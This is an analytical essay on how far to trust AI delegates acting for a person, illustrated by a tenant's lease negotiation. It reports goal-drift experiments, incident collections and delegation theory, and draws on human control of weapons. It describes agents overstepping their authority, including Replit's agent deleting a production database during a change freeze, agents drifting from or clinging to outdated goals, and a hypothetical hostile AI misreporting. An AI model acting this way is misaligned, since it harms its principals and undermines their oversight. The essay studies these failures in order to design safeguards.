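The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. When acting, a model has to come up with the act on its own, and nothing in the task mentions permission. But a personal delegate works under the same conditions, since nobody shows it a draft reply and asks whether the tenant should see it first. A developer who tests a delegate only by quizzing it will probably overestimate how often it checks with its user. The drop may also support using a separate automated reviewer, like the one in Claude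 Code's auto mode, because a reviewer is shown the proposed act.

The problem almost disappeared when an explicit policy settled the case. Pochampally gave three models such cases, and they decided correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that had almost stopped asking. The few mistakes under the plainly worded policies were all unnecessary questions. In 17 further decisions adapted from a test of shop assistants, the models had working tools and none attempted an unauthorised act.

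A written mandate should therefore list the specific acts that need approval instead of relying on the delegate's judgment. "Ask me before anything important" requires the delegate to decide what is important, which these models did badly. "Ask me before you sign, send a document or state my income" leaves the delegate much less to decide, and would have covered the question the tenant forgot.

Her replies need the same precision. The fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led an agent to act in 117 of 120 cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing. If her delegate asks whether to sign today or wait until Friday, tapping "yes" doesn't tell it which to do.

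Near-perfect results on short tests don't mean that a delegate will follow a mandate for two months. The tests kept the rule in view, whereas a long negotiation might go through several compactions that could lose it. Agents have also broken explicit rules in real use. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on all changes.

The software should therefore store the mandate outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it, and give it to the model again after every summary. The tenant can also withhold access to her bank balance and payslips, so that the delegate has much less to reveal if it loses the rule about her income.

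### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Much of the experimental work on drift goes back to Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift. They had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step of the simulation was one quarter of trading. The agents received news stories and emails that encouraged them to act against their goal, for example by praising rival funds for their profits, but that never included an instruction to change it.

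The researchers first ran each agent without any pressure and measured the share of its budget that it put into stocks that suited the goal, φ<sub>b</sub>. They then measured the same share in the test run, φ<sub>e</sub>. The drift score was

φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>,

or zero if the difference was negative. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone, and 60% under pressure, scored 0.2.

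When the four models tested were simply told that their goal was profit, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. They drifted much less when they were told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions.

That wording wasn't enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to the emissions goal after 64 steps, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments).

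Agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. They often went back to buying suitable stocks but didn't sell the unsuitable ones they already held. Suppose the tenant tells her delegate to be accommodating until the landlord repairs the heating, and then to push for a lower rent. A delegate with this weakness might stop making new concessions after the repair but leave the old ones in place.

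To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift scores rose as the gibberish accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

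### Newer models, and drift they inherit

A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran newer models through the same simulation (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to their assigned goals through 30 steps of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

GPT-4o mini then ran the fund for 30 steps, drifting from its goal, before a newer model took over for ten more. Several of the newer models continued the drift. Some apparently identified the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the goal had also changed partway through.

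Personal delegates may well switch models partway through a job. A provider might use a cheap model for routine messages and a stronger one for the final terms. The stronger model would read a history in which the tenant's side had conceded every point, and it might keep conceding.

These results are encouraging for short runs but are weak evidence about long ones. A delegate handling someone's post, bills and rent might take far more than forty steps in a year. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and there is no agreed standard for measuring how well the new ones keep to a goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes several proposed measures, all at an early stage.

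Drift is also hard to spot as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it emerges gradually from acts that each look plausible. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example from outside the laboratory, in which a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks to make a profit. Customers kept persuading it to lower prices and give things away. Any one discount might have been good for business, but the agent set prices to zero, bought a live fish, and eventually went broke.

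The tenant's $1,600 ceiling would stop this drift from raising her rent too far. She has no similar limit for repairs, notice periods or access to the flat, so a delegate could keep giving way on those indefinitely. Comparing her original aims each week with everything conceded so far would be more likely to reveal the problem than reviewing each message.

### When the person has changed her mind

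It is harder to test whether a delegate is acting on an out-of-date record, because it may be doing exactly what it was told. One experiment by Menon and colleagues comes close to testing this. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its main instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

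So even if the tenant remembers to edit her mandate when she gets the new job, some agents may continue with the old plan because their history is full of it. Starting a fresh conversation with the new mandate would avoid this, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned about the landlord. If she doesn't edit the mandate, a more obedient model won't help.

Permissions can also change after an agent has saved the data they cover. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot assistant continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private. A delegate could keep a copy of the tenant's payslips after she withdrew its access to the folder, so cancelling access needs to include deleting what the delegate has saved.

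As Habermolt's users showed, people rarely correct an agent's record of their views unprompted, so the delegate has to ask. Before signing the lease, it could check its most important assumption: "You told me in March that you want to stay another year. Is that still true?"

### Two collections of real failures

Two research groups published collections of agent failures in autumn 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which something had gone wrong between an agent and the people dealing with it. They defined "agent" broadly, and nearly two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, including chatbots. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 4,367 posts that described a total of 6,623 separate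 failures.

The categories don't match exactly, but the table shows the closest ones. An incident in the first collection can count under several headings.

| Failure | Share of the 695 incidents | Share of the 6,623 Reddit failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Going beyond the current task: 37.6% (261) | Acting outside the task: 7.5%; taking a consequential act without asking: 4.2% |
| Drift | Behaviour that shifts over repeated use: 8.1% (56) | Departing from the expected course or an agreed plan, not necessarily gradually: 11.5% |
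| Out-of-date record or permission | Authority that spreads beyond its original purpose: 6.3% (44) | Keeping to a plan after circumstances have changed: 0.5% |

The overreach failures in the Reddit data belong to a wider group of failures over how much the agent may do alone, which made up 15.7% of the total. This group also includes agents that asked too often, at 1.2%. Another 13.0% of the failures involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction.

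None of these figures gives the chance that a delegate will overreach on its next task. That would require a count of all delegated tasks, including the ones that went well, and neither collection has one. The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of those examined, but many of the others never described a task, and the person writing a post might have delegated one task or a thousand. People also tend to write about failures that are strange, damaging or infuriating.

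Even the counts of failures are incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched the two databases for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, but only six in both. They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their own search had left out, and 23 belonged in the collection. If the same share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents.

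Mittal and colleagues tested whether Reddit reports reflect what users experience. They showed 73 frequent users of agents written examples of failures and asked which had happened to them. How often a failure was reported on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. For example, of the 17 people asked whether an agent had given in to them against the evidence, 15 said yes, but this accounted for only 1.4% of the failures reported on Reddit.

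The users' own memories weren't much better, as only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before they saw the examples. The users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, a collection of reports will have the least information on the failures a principal most needs to know about.

The companies that run delegates could measure how often delegates act without authorisation. They could draw a random sample of finished tasks, show each user a plain list of what the agent did, and ask which acts she had authorised. Repeating this with the same users after a week, three months and a year would show whether the share of unauthorised acts grows. It would also help to ask each user what she wants now before showing her the delegate's record of her preferences, because she might otherwise agree with a record that is months out of date.

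## How much discretion to grant a delegate whose aims differ from yours

Suppose such measurements showed that the tenant's delegate usually understands her but is a little too eager to close deals. She would still have to decide how much to let it do, because it knows the market far better than she does. Economists call this the delegation problem. The principal has the right to decide, but the agent knows more and wants something slightly different. In the standard version, the principal can't change what the agent wants by paying it, so she can only choose which acts to permit.

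### The best ceiling for an eager delegate

Suppose the right rent for the tenant to accept is somewhere between $1,500 and $1,625. If she holds out for less, she risks losing the flat, and if she agrees to more, she overpays. The delegate has studied demand and knows the right figure, but to the tenant every figure in the range seems equally likely. Because the delegate is eager to close the deal, it aims $25 too high.

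The standard model puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. The best act is θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between θ and the act chosen. The delegate aims at θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. (In the earlier formula for when to make a delegate wait, *b* was the chance of a mistake.) Here $25 is a fifth of the $125 range, so *b* is 0.2. The tenant has three simple options:

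- **Decide alone.** Without information, her best choice is the middle of the range, $1,562.50. Her average loss is 1/12.
- **Delegate fully.** The act is always *b* too high, so the loss is *b*².
- **Set a ceiling at 1 − *b*.** The delegate may choose anything up to 0.8 on the scale, or $1,600. For *b* up to 1/2, the average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The last formula, *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, is the sum of two parts. When θ is below 1 − 2*b*, the ceiling doesn't bind and the delegate overshoots by *b*, which contributes *b*²(1 − 2*b*). When θ is higher, the delegate stops at the ceiling and the error is spread evenly from *b* too high to *b* too low, which contributes (2/3)*b*³.

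| Bias | Best ceiling | Loss if she decides alone | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ($12.50) | $1,612.50 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 ($25) | $1,600 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 ($37.50) | $1,587.50 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 ($62.50) | $1,562.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.2, the three losses correspond to typical errors in the monthly rent of about $36, $25 and $21. At 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a ceiling is still better. At 0.5, the ceiling falls to the figure she would have picked herself, and the delegate always chooses it, so its knowledge no longer helps her.

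The economist Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977 and published it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts his proof that in this standard case the principal can do no better than to permit an unbroken range of acts. It also states that the best ceiling is the act the principal would choose if she knew only that the ceiling was binding. The $1,600 ceiling binds when the right rent is between $1,575 and $1,625, which average $1,600.

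*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) tests this result when the bias depends on the situation. A range is still best if the bias varies only a little, but if it varies a lot, the principal should offer just two acts. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of permitted acts more generally and shows that it is a range when the two sides' aims are similar enough. So if the delegate is fairly well aligned, there is a better reason than convenience to use a simple spending ceiling.

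The tenant could instead ask the delegate for advice and make the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by handing over the decision, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Advice loses information because each side adjusts for the other. If she knows that the delegate overshoots by $25, she will subtract $25. A delegate that expects this will add more, so she cannot rely on its exact figures. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of advice, the most she can learn at a bias of 0.2 is whether the right rent is above or below $1,512.50. Her average loss is then 0.061, compared with 0.040 under full delegation.

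An AI delegate may not change its advice to offset its user's corrections. If it overshoots by $25 regardless of how she uses its advice, she can subtract $25 and get almost exactly what she wants. A known, stable bias is therefore less of a problem in software than in an ambitious employee.

### When approval is worth the wait

The following illustration, which doesn't come from any of these papers, adds an approval step to the model. The tenant keeps the ceiling and also reviews each deal before the delegate completes it. Waiting costs her *d*, on the same scale as the losses. She catches a share *q* of the delegate's departures from the best act and corrects them fully, while the rest go through unchanged. If *C* is the loss with the ceiling alone, her total loss with approval is

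(1 − *q*) × *C* + *d*.

This is below *C* only if *d* < *q* × *C*.

At a bias of 0.2, a reviewer who catches 90% of departures should accept a delay if its harm is no more than about 0.026. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the limit is only about 0.004. In terms of rent, the first limit equals the harm of settling $20 away from the right figure, and the second equals the harm of settling $8 away.

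Approving each deal can therefore leave a tenant worse off than setting the right ceiling and never looking again, which gives an average loss of 0.029. Even if she catches every departure, she does worse than with the ceiling alone when the delay causes a loss of more than 0.029. If she sets no ceiling, approves every deal within a second and catches 13.6% of the departures, her average loss is 0.035. She would have to catch about 27% of them to match the ceiling, and more if the approvals caused any delay.

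Approval also loses value quickly as delegates improve. If the bias halves to 0.1, the longest delay worth accepting from the careful reviewer falls by about 70%, to 0.008. The catch rate may fall too, since people tend to miss rare mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how well approval works. To correct a deal, the tenant has to know the right rent, and she doesn't. Unlike some dangerous commands, a rent that is $25 too high doesn't look wrong. The delegate could help by attaching the rents of similar flats to its request, though the tenant would then be relying on it to choose them fairly.

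Often the principal can't correct a deal, only refuse it and keep what she had. Dessein found that keeping such a veto usually leaves her worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is that an agent that fears refusal proposes whatever she will accept, which may not be what its information supports. Marino (2007) disputed this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In his model, a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor proposals it would otherwise have pursued. For an AI delegate, the question is whether it makes better proposals when it knows a person will see them. Researchers could test this by telling some delegates that nobody will check.

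### Formal and real authority

A principal can have the right to make every decision and still control very few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, an agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can also investigate, which takes effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she does best to accept the recommendation, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal still has formal authority.

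A tenant who approves everything her delegate sends her has only formal authority. She may be sensible to do so, since she has no better information and the delegate is usually right. But if she learns enough to judge for herself in one case out of seven, the delegate in effect decides the other six.

The value of her formal authority is easy to work out if the delegate always knows the options. Let her best option be worth *B*, and let the delegate's favourite give her a share α of that on average. If she learns enough to judge with probability *E*, then keeping the last word gives her *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × α*B*, while giving it up gives her α*B*. The difference is

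*E* × (1 − α)*B*.

This is the chance that she really judges, multiplied by what the delegate's preferences cost her. The approval threshold above has the same form.

Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to the agent even when the principal keeps formal authority. One is overload, because a boss with too many subordinates investigates each proposal less. A tenant whose delegate also handles her insurance, bills and post is in a similar position. Another is urgency. In their model of a product with a limited life, each day of investigation uses up some of the profit, so the principal checks less when the product's life is shorter, and should approve without checking if she trusts the agent enough. An offer that expires in ten minutes shifts real authority to the delegate in the same way, even if the settings still require the tenant's approval.

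They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can later stop the project at a cost. She stops it only when continuing would lose her more than that. If the tenant could cancel a signed lease for $150, she would ignore a clause that cost her $40 and cancel over one that cost her $900, so her limited attention would go to the larger mistakes.

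Some of the reasons companies have for giving up formal authority don't obviously apply to software. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, and he may turn down a job that gives him no say. An AI delegate presumably searches just as hard whether or not the tenant has the last word, and it doesn't need persuading to take the job. She therefore loses less than an employer would by keeping formal authority, and the main drawback is the delay.

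### Deciding when to act

Many of a delegate's decisions are about timing, such as when to accept an offer. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) found that the value of delegating these decisions depends on whether the agent prefers to act too early or too late, because the principal can wait longer but can't go back and act earlier.

Their simplest example applies to a lease if we stretch its timescale to forty days. Suppose the best day for the tenant to sign is equally likely to be any day from day 10 to day 50 of her search, and only the delegate knows which.

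If the delegate is biased toward waiting, it recommends signing five days after the best day for the tenant. She can then tell that she should have signed five days earlier, but signing now is the best option left, so she follows the advice. If no recommendation has come by day 45, she signs anyway. The delegate has no reason to mislead her before then, and she does as well as she could have done with any rule fixed in advance, so delegating the signature would add nothing.

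If the delegate is eager to finish, it will prefer to sign five days too early. When it recommends signing, the tenant's best response is to wait another five days. A delegate that expects this has a reason to distort its advice, which makes the advice less informative. Letting the delegate decide can then help. Full delegation is better than keeping control if the bias is small, but delegation that starts later is always better. In this example, the tenant should forbid the delegate to sign before day 15 and let it choose when to sign from then on.

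The eager delegate is probably the more relevant case, because buying agents in Magentic Marketplace often took the first proposal. An instruction not to sign before a certain date requires no approvals, and ordinary software can easily enforce it. The result for the patient delegate also depends on the tenant answering at once. If the recommended offer lasts ten minutes and she takes three hours to answer, she loses the offer by keeping control over the signature.

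### Where the model fails for AI delegates

In the standard model, the principal knows the bias exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic for AI systems. The experiments on drift suggest that the bias can also change during a job. The table shows the tenant's average loss if she sets the ceiling for the wrong bias.

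| Ceiling | If the delegate aims $25 too high | If it aims $50 too high |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600, the best for a $25 bias | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| $1,575, the best for a $50 bias | 0.040 | 0.075 |

If she expects a bias of $25 and it is actually $50, delegating is slightly worse than deciding alone, which gives a loss of 0.083. If she expects $50 and it is actually $25, she gives up some of the benefit but still does much better than she would without a delegate. That favours setting the ceiling for the largest bias she thinks plausible.

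He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, reach a similar conclusion for a principal who knows the largest possible bias but not the actual bias or how likely each situation is. If she wants to limit her worst-case loss, the best rule is the one designed for the largest bias. But when the bias is known and no more than 1/2, no fixed set of permitted acts, including a ceiling, has a worst-case loss below full delegation's *b*². Choosing the limits at random reduces this loss, but by their formula only from 0.040 to 0.039 at a bias of 0.2. The ceiling's advantage in the standard example therefore comes from knowing how likely each rent is, and a tenant who has no idea about rents shouldn't count on it.

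A ceiling on one term can also make the others worse. If the tenant caps the rent, a delegate eager to close might offer to pay for repairs instead. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, study a principal who knows which act the agent likes best but not what it will choose if she forbids it. In one of their examples, this uncertainty makes moderate limits useless, and the principal should give the agent either complete freedom or none. In another, complete freedom is best if the agent shares her aims on most of the terms, because restricting the few where they differ would disturb its choices on the rest. This is an argument against long lists of detailed limits, but it depends on judging every rule by the worst the agent might do.

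Herrmann and colleagues ask when a person should delegate to an AI if she is unsure of both its aims and its competence. To be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever, she needs nearly perfect alignment. She would have to agree with the AI's preferences once she knew them. But for a particular kind of decision, she can accept considerable misalignment if the AI is accurate enough or can do things she can't. The tenant might therefore sensibly let a delegate negotiate her rent while refusing it authority over her whole life.

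They add that an AI's abilities change which decisions come up. The landlord has little reason to make offers that expire in ten minutes to people who check their phones every three hours, but might start once most tenants have delegates that can sign. A comparison based on today's offers would then overstate how much she gains from the delegate.

The delegate may also have less information than it does in the model. If it has the same $25 bias but knows no more than the tenant, it aims for $1,587.50 every time, so the $1,600 ceiling never binds. Her average loss is then 0.123, about 50% more than if she had decided alone. Ball and Gao study agents who must make an effort to learn the situation, and find that the principal can encourage that effort by forbidding the act an uninformed agent would choose. A more direct remedy is to require evidence, such as five comparable rents, before the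 delegate may accept anything.

Squared losses leave out catastrophes. Suppose each negotiation carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that the delegate causes a loss of 100 on the same scale, such as by sending the tenant's savings to a fraudster. This adds 0.1 to her average loss and raises the total with a ceiling from 0.029 to 0.129, so she would do better to decide alone. With no delay, inattentive review that caught 13.6% of all errors would reduce the total only to 0.112, still worse than deciding alone, while attentive review that caught 90% would reduce it to 0.013. Attentive review is therefore worth a much longer wait when disaster is possible.

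It is usually safer to make the disaster impossible. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much patient information to give a medical AI that may be helpful or hostile. Checking its claims against known facts doesn't provide full protection. Suppose doctors know that 40% of patients need a treatment, and the AI can sort patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, but a hostile AI reports that two thirds of the larger group do and nobody else does. Its report matches the known total, and the doctors treat exactly the wrong people. But if only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can single out just 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment. The tenant can likewise give her delegate access to an account holding one month's rent, but not to her savings.

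The standard model also has only one principal and one agent. If 500 tenants hired 500 human negotiators, some would be too eager and others too stubborn, and their errors would partly cancel out. If the tenants all use the same AI model, and its bias adds $25 to each monthly rent, the landlord collects an extra $12,500 a month. Delegates then use those higher rents to judge the next renewal, so their estimate of the right rent rises too. A tenant who compares her lease with her neighbours' won't notice anything wrong, because their delegates made the same mistake. The company that provides the delegates could find the mistake by comparing thousands of their leases with leases that people negotiated for themselves, and then correct it for everyone at once.

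## Whether the weapons standard of meaningful human control carries over

Delegation theory is about how much freedom it is beneficial to give an agent, while the debate on autonomous weapons is about how much control people must keep even when giving it up would have benefits. The usual answer in that debate is "meaningful human control", the standard that a person's control must be real and not only formal. A tenant might want the same assurance about an AI agent acting for her.

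### From the loop to meaningful control

Engineers wrote about humans in the loop long before the phrase reached the weapons debate. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report from November 2012, helped spread the three-way division into in, on, and out of the loop. It argued that a weapon with too little human supervision is out of the loop, whatever its makers call it.

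Days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in 2023. The current version doesn't describe human control in terms of a loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

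The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out software that only recommends targets. DiNapoli considers this a gap and cites the Gospel, an Israeli system that suggests targets to human analysts. The Israeli army could assemble new targets with it faster than it attacked them. A rule that only the tenant may sign a lease has a similar gap if her AI agent filters the options first.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, began calling in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It wanted the people who plan and launch an attack to have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. It also wanted a human operator to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible to be accountable for the outcome. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, would not meet this standard.

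Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 expanded the list in 2016 in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, adding that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that timely intervention should be possible. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system could intervene. A person must also start the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant.

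Governments haven't agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. DiNapoli compares proposals from four organisations. Three of the proposals require that a person or system be able to intervene. He rejects this requirement, partly because militaries already use weapons that don't meet it. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. By his definition, a tenant who wrote a careful mandate for her agent and then lost her phone might still be in control, even though she could no longer intervene.

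### Two accounts of what makes control meaningful

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general theory in 2018. It has two conditions, and a system can meet both with nobody at the controls:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
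- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A delegate satisfies tracking if it renews the tenant's lease because she wants to stay and would have stopped if it had learned about her new job elsewhere. It fails if it keeps acting on her wishes from March after they change, even if it follows every instruction it has.

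Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks. The tenant knows what she wants but probably doesn't know how the model behaves after its software has summarised the conversation ten times. The developer knows more about the model but knows nothing about her lease. If tracing requires one person to understand both what the tenant wants and how the model behaves, perhaps nobody qualifies.

The theory also doesn't require the reasons to be the tenant's. A delegate that closely followed its developer's policies might be under meaningful human control, but the developer would have most of that control.

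Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the jobs that human control of a weapon is supposed to do. They identify three roles for the human:

- A **fail-safe actor** stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage. People are useful here because machines make different mistakes. For example, tests have found vision systems that mistook school buses for ostriches.
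- An **accountability attractor** is someone a court can hold responsible. Convicting a person of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge, and a commander who couldn't have predicted what a weapon would do may have neither.
- A **moral agency enactor** makes sure that a decision to harm a person comes from another person's intention, out of respect for the victim's dignity.

They think the level of control needed to fill these roles should depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. The table summarizes their proposal and adds a last column of suggested rough equivalents for the tenant.

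| Human control | When they would allow it | Possible equivalent for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target, perhaps from a program's suggestions | The default for every weapon | Deciding whether to move to another city |
| A program selects the target and a person must approve | Targets that people chose during planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas | Signing a lease on terms she has already agreed |
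| A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Purely defensive weapons that fire at objects, such as incoming shells | Counter-offers below her ceiling |
| A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Only if the area and time are so narrow that the choice is effectively a person's | Paying a fixed rent to one named account on one date |

Any exception to the default would need international agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini want more human control over weapons that learn, move in swarms or wait in the air for targets, because their behaviour is harder to predict. An AI delegate that learns from its negotiations would need closer supervision for the same reason.

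### Patriot and Phalanx

An operator who must approve each shot does not always have more control than one who can only stop the weapon, as the record of two American defence systems shows.

Patriot is an air-defence missile system that can require an operator to confirm each launch. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A British military inquiry found that the system had wrongly classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

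On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Operating this way suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even very rare errors could be expected to kill friendly crews.

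The crew that shot down the Tornado took the positive human action that Article 36 requires, but lacked adequate information. A tenant would be in a similar position if her phone showed only "Standard renewal at $1,590. Accept within ten minutes?"

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets, and the operator can only abort. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar-confusing chaff released by the battleship Missouri, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The ability to abort is little use when a burst ends before anyone can react. A former operator of the land-based version, quoted by DiNapoli, said that human involvement begins to reach the limits of human reaction.

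Using Phalanx to defend against incoming missiles has caused little ethical or legal dispute. It fires at objects rather than people, and a human chooses when to turn it on. A captain who turns it on only when missiles are likely and friendly aircraft are far away has arguably exercised more control than a Patriot operator who has a minute to decide, a wrong label on the screen and a partial view of the airspace.

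### The argument from speed

A person may not have time to assess a missile before it reaches a ship, so a defence that waits for approval may not work. The US directive therefore lets supervised weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons don't select humans as targets. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told the US Senate that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to keep up with "the speed of relevance".

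In *Foreign Affairs*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter go further and argue that people won't have the time or mental capacity to check what fast weapons do, and that competition pushes armies towards ever more automation. Supporters of giving AI agents broad authority make much the same argument about tenants and landlords.

DiNapoli replies that people can control a system without matching its speed. They can exercise control when they design and test it, operate it, and oversee it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his daughter and a neighbour's child, both four years old. The father can let his daughter walk ahead because he has already taught her to stop at the road, but he stays close to the neighbour's child. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also limit a weapon's targets, area, movement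 and time in use.

The Dutch government has argued that human control at the planning stage can be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that circumstances change after launch. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, and the enemy could move a radar next to a school during that time. Their objection is weaker when a weapon operates for less time and over a smaller area. Likewise, circumstances have much less time to change if the tenant's mandate is to accept one checked lease in the next ten minutes than if it lasts two months.

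DiNapoli also notes that the argument from competition would count against any restraint in war. That is a good reply for states, because a treaty can restrain both sides. It is weaker for the tenant, because limiting her own delegate does not slow the landlord's AI staff.

### Whether to drop "the loop"

DiNapoli wants the US military to stop using the phrase "in the loop", partly because people disagree about where the loop is. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must be able to do, so an operator who is asleep counts as in the loop as much as one who is awake. His other objection is that it draws attention away from the people who designed the system.

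He illustrates the second problem with the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain and a chief petty officer. Federal investigators then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure that others helped to cause. A tenant who taps "approve" on a misleading summary could be blamed in the same way.

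DiNapoli is right that the term "in the loop" sets no standard for the person it describes. But the term is still useful when the do-nothing test defines it, because a tenant needs to know whether her delegate will sign if she falls asleep. A person can also be in the loop without having meaningful control, as the Patriot crew was when it had little control over the launch.

Governments may eventually write a standard. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years on an international instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement uses the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". Most favour a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia are reluctant, and every decision needs consensus.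 The conference's president said the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with regulation. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover an AI agent that signs leases for a tenant. The standard of meaningful human control can help the tenant only if someone adapts it to her situation.

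### What carries over to a personal delegate

Control in advance carries over well, and a delegation envelope is an example of it. It may work even better for the tenant than for a commander, because a program can compare a rent with a ceiling far more reliably than a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. But Roff's requirement that the information still be relevant also applies. If local rents have fallen since the tenant set her ceiling, she no longer has the control she thinks she has.

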